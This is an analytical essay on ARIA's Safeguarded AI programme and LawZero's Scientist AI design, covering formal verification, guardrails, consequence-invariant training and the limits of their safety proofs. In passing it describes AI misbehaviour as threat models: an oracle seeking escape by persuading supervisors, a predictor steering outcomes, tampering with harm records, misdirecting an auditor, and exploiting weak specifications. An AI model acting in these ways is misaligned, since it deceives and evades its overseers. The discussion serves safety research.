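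ARIA thought that any one of these demonstrations would make the programme worthwhile, and that all three would reveal "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". It hoped the demonstrations would persuade scientists that people could restrict their use of frontier AI to systems with quantitative guarantees, and eventually use those systems to defend humanity against rogue AI. Once this defence had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, it would be "safe to unleash the full potential of superhuman AI agents". ARIA wanted to show that this could happen within 15 years, given an international agreement to follow the plan.

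Results on a simulated grid would be far from enough to support that conclusion. None of the three targets tested whether the defence would work, and ARIA didn't quantify "acceptable". But the thesis did at least name a condition that would have to hold before anyone released superhuman agents.

### The decision of November 2025

ARIA had set aside £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, for one British organisation to do the machine-learning work. In *TA2*, an early request for expressions of interest, ARIA said this organisation would develop AI that helps people write world models, AI that reasons correctly from them, AI that verifies plans against a specification, and methods of training controllers with guarantees. The organisation would work in secrecy because ARIA expected the research to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents.

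In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA cancelled the award. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, showed the same trend. Dalrymple therefore expected general-purpose models to supply many of the necessary abilities "by default". After hearing that ARIA would probably choose no team anyway, its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

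Dalrymple's explanation in the interview is about capabilities. It doesn't mention any change of view on alignment, and Dalrymple described the programme's vision as unchanged.

A year later, the bet looks good for proofs about software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

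In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) described how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, about one for every 250 that the checker can verify. ARIA's gatekeeper relies on the same split between what people must trust and what a checker can verify.

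These results mostly concern the third of the four jobs, verification. An AI agent also helped people write the Signal specifications, but the researchers had to model only a processor and a protocol, not customers, weather or ageing transformers, and they didn't train a controller. It is still unknown whether frontier models can help produce a certified controller that outperforms ordinary ones, and ARIA cancelled the project that would have tested this.

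### The second thesis

ARIA next dropped the planned second phase of its applications work, which would have put AI into physical systems such as power grids. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could sell access to powerful AI more safely by offering systems certified for particular jobs than by offering a general-purpose chatbot. The plan depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

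Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director before the new thesis appeared. As technical specialist, Ammann had in effect already run the programme alongside Dalrymple. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA. The teams building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme now aims for societal resilience, which means making important systems hard to attack or break, whatever AI other people deploy. Resilience was already part of the 2024 plan, but ARIA had expected to achieve it through widespread use of gatekeepers.

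ARIA now defines success in the narrow sense as "credible proof points": demonstrations of AI-assisted verification on consequential systems, and a toolkit that makes them possible. The planned toolkit has also grown. It would centre on a shared database where many AI agents could store models, specifications and proofs. The database would accept a theorem only after verifying its proof.

The toolkit will be open source, and Dalrymple hoped that frontier laboratories would use it to train their models. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker would be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is true of the proof itself, but training could still reward a model for meeting a weak specification, like the one in Lahiri's example that accepted an empty list. ARIA would also be helping laboratories improve their models'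 reasoning, which is in tension with the secrecy it had planned for its own machine-learning work.

### Why ARIA chose cybersecurity

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, Ammann argues for starting with security. AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to write a fix and install it on old systems that can't easily be switched off. Attackers can exploit the bug until they do, and each fix closes only one hole. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone installs the software.

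Security also suits formal methods because the world model can be much smaller. In its call for proposals, ARIA defines "pure cyber" attacks as those that work only by sending data to code running on hardware. Engineers can in principle specify everything that such code is allowed to do and prove that no input makes it do anything else. People designed the processors and protocols involved, so these have fewer unknown mechanisms than a human body. Writing the model is still hard, because manufacturers often describe their processors only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

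This definition leaves out attacks that trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system, compromise a supplier or measure a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs for all the world's software would leave more than half of the losses.

### How one could check a proof point

ARIA's call includes an example based on WireGuard, software that encrypts traffic between devices. A company that uses WireGuard also needs a control plane, a program that decides which devices may connect to which and sends them the keys and settings they need. A funded team could prove that only authorised devices can find and reach each resource, even as devices join, change keys and leave. If the company cancelled a stolen laptop's access, for example, the control plane could no longer issue settings that let the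 laptop reach the payroll server. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that nobody gives a valid identity to an impostor.

This criterion does well on the five questions used earlier. It states an exact property, a program can check it and return pass or fail, and a valid proof shows that the property holds for every sequence of events. Outsiders can repeat the check before anyone installs the software, because ARIA requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. The list of remaining assumptions is short. The 2024 controller would probably have been harder for outsiders to check, because its developers were supposed to protect their models and most of their algorithms from leaks.

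ARIA also plans to test what the proofs don't cover. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. The red team has less time than the HACMS hackers, who had six weeks for each round, and the plan was for it to handle three to five projects at once. However, it can watch each system's development from the start and use AI to prepare.

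The success of the programme as a whole will be harder to judge. "Credible proof points" doesn't specify how many systems teams must verify, how large they must be, or who has to find the results credible. ARIA will judge projects on qualities such as the completeness of the specification, the realism of the assumed threats and performance against the red team, but it sets no minimum for any of them. Teams also agree a new target with ARIA in every cycle. This makes sense while AI is improving quickly, but it lets a team that fails move to an easier target. By contrast, the 2024 controller would clearly have failed if it had lost to an uncertified one.

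Some of ARIA's other aims are even vaguer. Its work on social questions would succeed if specifications came "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", but nobody has a test for that. ARIA calls the adoption of verified components by infrastructure operators and similar users "the programme's ultimate test of success". Adoption is easier to measure, but much of it would probably come after the programme ends.

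### What the new targets say about superhuman AI

If every cybersecurity project succeeded, people would know that no attacker could break the proved property of any verified component by sending it data, as long as the assumptions held. This would apply even to a superhuman AI, because a proof covers every possible input, including those that only a very intelligent attacker would think of. This guarantee would be directly useful for containing AI agents, which is one aim of the funded projects.

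But a capable AI could attack an unverified component instead, or persuade somebody to let it in. ARIA doesn't say how much of the world's software would have to be verified before superhuman agents were safe to release, and the second thesis has no equivalent of the 2024 claim about unleashing them.

Dropping that claim was reasonable, because it relied on an unlikely agreement and the programme's demonstrations could never have confirmed it. Losing the controller matters more, because it would have provided evidence on whether a learned system can be both provably safe and better than its competitors. That is the central question for anyone who wants to put AI inside a gatekeeper. ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. It is considering another call for applications in 2027, which would give the teams it selects a year at most.

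ARIA's choice of cybersecurity also puts it in competition with much richer organisations. It says its programmes should pursue things that are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a proof point was a verified firewall to secure connections over the open internet. Within a year, Google DeepMind had verified software that does a closely related job for Signal. ARIA expects its teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle, so they are unlikely to compete successfully on scale. They have a better chance of contributing by working on components for power and water systems, which AI companies have less reason to choose, and on the theory needed for physical systems.

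### Results from the funded teams

The applications work began with nine teams across the UK, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and identified the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation for the original target, but ARIA doesn't report that the team has a certified controller.

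The theory teams are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of their projects as closed and others as active. The active ones include Mirco Giacobbe's work at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates, the kind used in the boiler example.

Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a score that never rises as a system runs, and finding one can prove that the system stays stable. If engineers can combine the scores of separate parts, they might be able to verify a power grid one substation at a time instead of all at once.

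The eight cybersecurity projects have had little time to produce results. ARIA planned to start the first of them on 1 September 2026. If those projects started on schedule, they finished one cycle in late October and are now partway through a second. About eight cycles fit before the end of November 2027. The results reported so far don't include any of the three demonstrations that ARIA planned in 2024.

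### Whether frontier models will stay steerable

ARIA assumes that AI agents can do much of the verification without people having to trust them blindly. That assumption is safe for proofs, because the proof checker checks them, but not for specifications, which the programme wants AI to help people write and audit.

Suppose AI agents draft 26,000 lines of specifications for a network, and one line fails to cover devices that rejoin after losing access. The checker will still accept a proof that the network meets this specification. An auditor might find the omission, but would probably need another AI model to search for it. That model may well point out the problem if it does what people ask, but it could direct the auditor's attention elsewhere if it has aims of its own.

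ARIA's 2024 plan reduced this risk by keeping the modelling assistants at roughly human ability. That limit is harder to maintain now that the programme relies on whatever frontier models can do. ARIA lists as an open question "whether we should assume frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030", and says it will monitor how well alignment methods work as models become more capable. It doesn't say what evidence would make it change its plans. The programme's success therefore depends partly on frontier laboratories' own methods of making models safe, which ARIA argued in 2024 couldn't be relied on.

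## Scientist AI and the guarantee in the limit of data and compute

A proof checker cannot check the advice that ARIA's programme takes from frontier models. Scientist AI is meant to make an AI's advice trustworthy by changing how developers train the AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Its simplest safety result describes what would happen if computing power grew without limit. LawZero presents the whole argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

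### From raw text to a guarded answer

If the internet filled up with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI*.

LawZero would therefore rewrite every source before training, to separate "X is true" from "A said X". In Bengio and colleagues' example, a false claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², becomes a true record that the society stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results enter the dataset as facts. Almost everything else, including most published scientific theories, enters as a written statement with its source and date.

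This changes how much evidence a large number of posts provides. Suppose 1,000 posts claim that the Earth is flat. If each were an independent observation, three times as likely on a flat Earth as on a round one, together they would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 3¹⁰⁰⁰. But suppose they come from one club that repeats its own slogans, and such a club is three times as likely to exist on a flat Earth. Then the 1,000 posts together multiply the odds by only 3, and a few good measurements easily outweigh them.

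The Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05 to the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes for the Predictor to consider. Suppose someone wants to know whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes that a storm is coming. The Predictor puts the chance of a storm at 30%, and the chance of closure at 80% with a storm and 10% without one. The overall chance of closure is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%, and people can read the reasoning behind it. If the Predictor had directly answered 60%, training would penalise the inconsistency.

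Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes. For the Flat Earth record, the Predictor must assign a probability to the upward acceleration itself, as well as to other explanations, such as a false belief shared by a group. This trains the Predictor to estimate the probability of facts even in subjects where the dataset contains only opinions.

People don't have to trust the Explainer, because the Predictor evaluates whatever the Explainer proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier, the arrangement that ARIA's gatekeeper also uses. The comparison is generous to Scientist AI, because people can understand all of a proof checker's code, whereas the Predictor is a large neural network.

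Finally, the guardrail determines whether to release the answer. The surrounding software queries the Predictor twice more, for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and for the probability if it doesn't. In LawZero's example, a user enters the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives this a probability of 55%, but it also gives a 30% probability that releasing that figure will cause harm, so the system withholds the figure.

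The formal rule compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm were 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the odds would rise from 1/99 to 3/7, a factor of about 42. The system would withhold the answer if this factor exceeded a limit chosen by its designers. Such a limit can allow a large increase in risk and block a tiny one. A limit of 3 would allow an answer that raised the risk from 10% to 20%, but block one that raised it from one in a million to four in a million. Bengio and colleagues round very small probabilities up to a fixed floor, which could prevent the second result but not the first. Designers would probably want to limit the increase in probability as well.

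Much of this system is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for rewriting the sources but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also intend to train the Predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people.

### Honest answers can be wrong

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest Predictor's answers depend on the prior, the candidate models and the data, not on the effects the answers would have, and they can still be wrong.

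In the earlier valve example, the honest probability that a flagged valve is faulty is about 15%, even if this particular valve turns out to be faulty. A Predictor would also be honest in reporting 15% if its record of the inspection's error rate were wrong. If the inspection actually flagged 20% of sound valves instead of the recorded 5%, the correct probability would be about 4%.

A forecaster can also be accurate without being honest. LawZero imagines a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then makes the forecast come true by throwing the game. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts about events it can influence might learn to do the same.

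To establish that the AI is honest, outsiders therefore need evidence about how it produces its answers, not just a count of correct forecasts. This is why LawZero focuses so much on the training process.

### Training that ignores consequences

Some earlier research on question-answering AIs, often called oracles, assumed that the AI had bad motives. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models an oracle whose goal is to escape, perhaps by persuading its supervisors to release it. One proposed safeguard is to let the oracle choose only from a limited set of answers that people believe to be safe. LawZero wants to train a Predictor that is very unlikely to acquire such a goal.

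Scientist AI uses consequence-invariant training, in which nothing selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause. A company choosing between two trained versions may keep the one that better fits a fixed dataset, but it may not choose one because its answers pleased customers or prevented accidents after release. It may still use records of what happened after release as ordinary evidence in a new training run. The rule may be hard to follow over many generations of a product, because a company that replaces an unpopular Predictor is also selecting by consequences.

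The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Suppose the system publishes the chance that a bank will fail. A forecast of 5% keeps depositors calm, so the true chance stays at 5%, but a forecast of 90% starts a run that raises the true chance to 90%. During training, the Predictor learns to answer questions such as "If the system published 90%, how likely would the bank be to fail?" Separate code, which people can audit, then chooses between the two forecasts that would be correct if published, for example by taking the safer one. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting accurate answers to such questions as an open problem.

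Consequence-invariance also has a mathematical definition. If the past and the prior treat certain possible futures exactly alike, then swapping those futures in a Predictor must not change how the training process treats it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk, in which a marker moves one step left or right along the whole numbers. If the Predictor gives a probability between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the Predictor could steer the marker without making a mistake.

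Because left and right are mirror images here, a consequence-invariant Predictor has to satisfy this condition at every position *z*:

*Q*(right at −*z*) = 1 − *Q*(right at *z*)

A Predictor that steered the marker towards 10 might give 75% at both 5 and −5. The condition rules this out because 75% at 5 requires 25% at −5, which pushes the marker away from 10.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. Because 0 is its own mirror image, the Predictor could still steer the marker towards it by giving 25% at 5 and 75% at −5. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's queries can express them, which they don't analyse. This second limit seems serious because it is hard to say what the mirror image of a pandemic or a coup would be, so the random walk gives little idea of how much protection to expect in practice.

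The exact posterior is provably consequence-invariant. A Predictor that is still in training may not be, because its errors can be biased towards one side, so the requirement applies to the training process instead. Auditors could search the training code for signals that reward good or bad consequences. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, and that they have yet to work out exactly how it relates to the simpler ban on such signals.

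Critics doubt that the line between predicting and acting is as sharp as LawZero suggests. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which presented the 2025 version of Scientist AI, one commenter observed that a model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if somebody labels its outputs as moves. Another replied that agents are worrying because they choose outputs to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent those outcomes, so the outputs depend on how people will respond. An oracle's answer should stay the same whatever people plan to do with it. This explains the distinction usefully, but it assumes that developers have built the oracle they intended.

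### What more compute and more data would do

Compute and data improve the Predictor's answers in different ways. Suppose an inspection has flagged a valve, and a poorly trained Predictor puts the chance of a fault at 40%. More training should bring this down to the posterior, 15%, but finding out whether the valve is faulty requires more data, no matter how much computing power is available. If two further independent inspections also flag the valve, the posterior rises to 77% after the first and 98% after the second.

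The first limit concerns compute. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the posterior, and they assume that, with enough compute, training gets the Predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior on almost all the queries it receives in use. They prove that unjustified confidence then becomes vanishingly rare. For example, the share of queries on which the Predictor assigns a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90% falls towards zero.

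That result is about the share of queries that get overconfident answers, so a few unusual queries, possibly including dangerous ones, could still get them. If the Predictor is overconfident on one query in a million, that query could be about the weather or about a new pathogen.

The posterior has a definite value even for things nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. If developers knew that the Predictor's estimates were always within 0.2 percentage points of the posterior, they could keep the posterior risk of each allowed action at or below 1% by blocking any action with an estimate above 0.8%. But they usually can't calculate the posterior to check how far off the estimates are, and the paper leaves this problem to future work.

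The second limit concerns data. As developers add informative records, the posterior approaches a limit that reflects all the information in the data. If there is eventually enough information to determine whether a statement is true, that limit is certainty. Otherwise some doubt remains, however much data developers add. More data helps only if it is informative, so a thousand copies of the first inspection report would leave the probability for the valve at 15%.

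Safety in the limit follows from the first of these results and one further condition, for a fixed dataset. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, a guardrail that uses the Predictor comes to behave like one that uses the posterior. An appendix to the paper expresses the conclusion roughly as:

lim *a*(*Qₜ*) = *a*(*Pₙ*) ≤ *A*

Here *Qₜ* is the Predictor after an amount *t* of training, and *Pₙ* is the posterior given a dataset of *n* records. The quantity *a* measures how much the guarded system raises the log-odds of a specified harm over its whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. *A* is the largest increase that the guarded system's designers accept.

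The further condition, the inequality on the right, means that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues don't prove this. Limiting the risk from each answer isn't enough, because small increases add up. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 1 in 10,000 and each of 1,000 answers raises the odds by only 1%. The odds grow by a factor of about 21,000, and the chance of harm reaches 68%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume the condition for each deployment, perhaps by dividing a fixed budget of risk among the answers.

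"Safe" here also means safe according to the posterior. If the dataset contains too little about a toxin, the posterior may put a low probability on harm from publishing its recipe, and the system would still satisfy the formula. More compute can't fix this. Bengio and colleagues separate their theorems from the question of whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards.

### Which parts are proved

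Bengio and colleagues use the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow by deduction, and "claim" and "assumption" for those that rest on informal argument. The main parts of the case in the limit have the following status:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| At least one of the candidate causal models is correct (a realisable model class) | Required, with an informal argument |
| The growing dataset reveals everything that observations could show about the correct model | Required |
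| The dataset correctly separates facts from claims | Required, without a finished method |
| The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has chosen them to steer the answers | Argued for the prior, assumed for the data |
| The causal laws that explain the past also govern the future | Required |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend (adequate semantics) | Assumed, with an informal argument |
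| Facts about the world play a central part in the best explanations of what people say | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on almost all queries in use | Assumed |
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare | Proved, if training converges as assumed |
| For statements that the data settle, the Predictor approaches the posterior's own limit | Proved, given enough compute and informative data |
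| The Predictor is accurate | Argued from the statements above |
| The posterior's guardrail is adequate | Assumed, or checked for each deployment |
| The system is safe in the limit | Follows if the Predictor is accurate and the guardrail adequate |

The guarantee requires a correct candidate model because a posterior can put almost all its probability on a wrong one. In the boiler example, suppose the pressure rises with probability 0.2 at each step, but the only candidates are 0.05 and 0.1. After 200 steps with 40 rises, the posterior would put almost all its probability on 0.1. The estimated risk of a burst would then be about a sixth of the permitted limit, while the true risk would be nearly ten times the limit.

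Bengio and colleagues reply that their candidates include anything people can express in language, mathematics or computer code of any length, which covers every known scientific theory. This is a good answer for the ideal posterior, but a Predictor of limited size might still have no good approximation of the correct model.

The assumption that the data is neutral is a weaker point. The paper says it would be hard to choose records that made an honest posterior cause a particular harm, and very unlikely to happen by accident. But it excludes deliberate attacks of this kind from its analysis, and many people would have a motive to influence a widely trusted oracle.

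### The more cautious guardrail of 2024

The earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) deals differently with uncertainty about which model is right. It compares the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this person sees.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and imply risks of 0.1%, 1% and 20% from an action. The probability-weighted average risk is about 2.4%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. The 2024 method instead selects the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, here the third, and uses its risk estimate of 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

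The paper proves that, after enough data, this cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The result requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and the correct theory must have a prior probability above zero. The paper doesn't calculate how much data is enough.

A second result allows each observation to depend on earlier ones. The guardrail uses the highest risk estimate from any theory whose posterior probability is above a cut-off. To be 99% confident that this never underestimates the true risk, designers have to set the cut-off below a hundredth of the correct theory's prior probability. If that prior is one in a million, the cut-off has to be below one in 100 million. Nobody knows the correct theory's prior, so designers can't be sure that the cut-off is low enough.

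In 2024 Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which explodes if a payout is too high. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting. With a low cut-off, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high cut-off, the machine often exploded. With a cut-off in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the simple average. Even a guardrail given the correct theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per turn, since a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

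The 2024 paper also describes a problem that more data may not solve. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another might predict when somebody records it. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate. If an AI system tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second, wrong theory. A cautious guardrail is likely to take both theories into account, so it could block the first attempt at tampering.

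The 2026 design doesn't require this extra caution. Its guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate, which approximates the weighted average, and relies on conservative limits. The design makes more progress on two problems the 2024 paper left open: how to describe harm in ordinary language, and what happens when the trained Predictor is imperfect. It includes a separate bound for the second problem.

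### Objections to the accuracy argument

Some statements may be neither true nor false, which would leave the Predictor no truth to approach. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false in the way that a statement about the weather can. Bengio and colleagues reply that the dataset needs only "A said that torture is wrong", which everyone agrees is either true or false, and they don't promise that the Predictor will find moral truths. This deals with the training data, but people still have to decide what counts as harm, and the guarantee is weak if they define harm in terms whose meaning is disputed.

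A more serious worry is that the Predictor could learn the wrong meaning of "X is true". In history or psychology, almost every record describes what somebody said. The Predictor might take "X is true" to mean "experts agree that X", which would fit most of those records equally well.

Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact about the world can explain many claims, measurements and contradictions at once, so it is a simpler explanation than a separate account of each speaker. They also expect the Predictor to learn the difference between "X is true" and "A said X" in fields with measurements and carry it over to others, but they accept that experiments have to confirm this. They propose testing whether its answers stay the same when people paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether the two kinds of statement get suitably different answers. A Predictor that treated "X is true" as "experts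 agree that X" could still give the same answers after translation, so the most informative tests would use cases in which the experts were wrong.

A network may also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer helps because it has to put its reasoning into words that affect the final probability, but its designers acknowledge that some knowledge might never appear in those words. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that this is tolerable because the system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. That is reassuring for a scientific question, where a missing answer only causes delay, but less so for a guardrail, which may allow a dangerous action if the Predictor fails to use knowledge it contains.

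The posterior can't be calculated exactly, and real datasets are finite. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy results hold only in the limit, and that in practice designers should leave a margin for error and withhold doubtful answers. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the system would also estimate how reliable each answer was, so that it could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. This would help with ordinary gaps in its knowledge. But the same network may produce both the answer and the reliability estimate, so an unusual query could make both wrong.

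*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, questions whether unlimited data would be enough, arguing that nobody can find the correct causal model from observations without causal assumptions or experiments. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may give it mainly to the sickest patients. If the records don't include how sick the patients were, more records won't tell us which explanation is right.

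One commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Scientist AI's dataset would also include the results of past experiments. These are good replies for well-studied subjects, but for a new drug or a new kind of AI system, the posterior might stay divided between the explanations. That would accurately reflect the uncertainty but might not help a guardrail much.

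Another critic, in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggested that a superintelligent Predictor could choose among several world models that all fit the data, each giving a consistent set of answers, without people noticing. A Predictor that reports the exact posterior can't make such a choice. If two equally probable models put the risk from an action at 10% and 90%, the posterior risk is 50%, and a Predictor that reported 10% would be wrong about the posterior. But people could detect the error only if they had another way to estimate the posterior, and a Predictor with limited compute will always make some errors.

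## What Scientist AI guarantees with finite compute

Any Predictor that LawZero trains will have limited compute, so its estimates will differ from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove their results for unlimited data and computation, and the finite-compute gap is the difference between those results and what holds for a Predictor trained in practice. They try to close this gap with a safety margin on each estimate and a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but both depend on numbers that nobody yet knows how to calculate.

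### Setting a margin without knowing the error

In their limit result, Bengio and colleagues assume that the error shrinks to zero, but they don't state a rate. Suppose a fast training method has an error of 10/*m* percentage points after *m* months, while a slow method's error stays at 10 points for a thousand years before it starts to shrink. Both errors approach zero in the limit, but after six months the fast method's error is below 2 points and the slow method's is still 10. A developer can't use the result to work out which method a real training run resembles. The developer can watch the training loss fall, but the loss is an average over many queries, so it may be low even when the error on a few dangerous queries is large.

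A safety margin works only if designers know how large the error might be. Suppose the limit is again a posterior risk of 1%, and the Predictor estimates 0.6% with an error of at most 0.5 percentage points. The posterior risk could be as high as 1.1%, so the system must block the action. If the designers wrongly believed that the error was at most 0.3 points, the system would allow it. If the error could be more than 1 point, the system would have to block every action, because the risk could exceed the limit even when the estimate was zero.

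Bengio and colleagues call the maximum error δ. The system is supposed to estimate its own uncertainty, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantee didn't formally need this.

Even a good estimate of δ may be wrong for some queries. If it holds for all but one query in a million, a guardrail that checks ten million actions a day will rely on a wrong margin about ten times a day. An untrusted agent could make this much worse by searching for such queries. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is "hopeless" because a guardrail based on a neural network will always make some mistakes. The paper leaves adversarial queries out of its analysis.

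### A limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor

The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous even behind its guardrail. The theorem doesn't require knowing δ.

As in the limit result, designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and the largest increase in its odds that they will accept over the whole deployment. A Predictor is dangerous if the guarded system raises the odds by more than this. For example, suppose the chance of the event is 1 in a million if the system never answers, and designers would accept a tenfold increase in the odds. A Predictor that raised the chance to 1 in 50,000 would be dangerous, whether it was scheming or had learned something false.

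The proof groups Predictors into loss bands, which are narrow ranges of training loss, such as 0.1 to 0.2. The loss is zero for the exact posterior and positive for anything else. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they may make errors on very different inputs.

Before training, a network's parameters are random. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under this random start. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. The theorem then takes three steps:

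1. At the start, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most *R*_shell.
2. At any point in training, the dangerous fraction in every band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell.
3. A trained Predictor must be in one of the bands. Its overall chance of being dangerous is a weighted average of the bands' dangerous fractions, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

Therefore:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

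Suppose there are three bands and *C*_bad is 1,000:

| Loss band | Dangerous fraction at the start | Highest possible fraction after training | Chance that the trained Predictor is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| Low | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 | 60% |

The weighted average of the third column is about 1 in 1,600. The theorem's limit is simpler and slightly weaker because it uses only the worst band. *R*_shell is 10⁻⁶, so the limit is 1,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000.

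If *C*_bad were 1,000,000, the limit would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem requires *C*_bad to be finite, but a finite value can still be too large for the theorem to be useful. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous in every band at the start, a training process that always produced a dangerous Predictor would still satisfy the theorem, with a *C*_bad of 1,000,000.

Unlike the limit result, the theorem applies at every step of training, so it covers a Predictor that developers release long before it reaches the posterior. But its bound doesn't improve as training continues. The bound also applies to only one Predictor at a time, so the total risk grows as developers train more of them.

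The choice of acceptable risk also affects *R*_shell, because a stricter limit on harm makes more Predictors count as dangerous. If the guardrail would be inadequate even with the exact posterior, Predictors very close to the posterior would be dangerous, so *R*_shell could be close to 1.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In a November 2025 talk, Bengio explained an earlier version of this argument with the board game Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn and a player must make 100 moves, the chance of winning by playing at random is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

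The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severely harming 100 healthy users takes 100 harmful replies to each, and that the guardrail has to misjudge all 10,000 replies for this to happen. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. *R*_shell depends on how many Predictors make the whole pattern of errors, however the errors are related.

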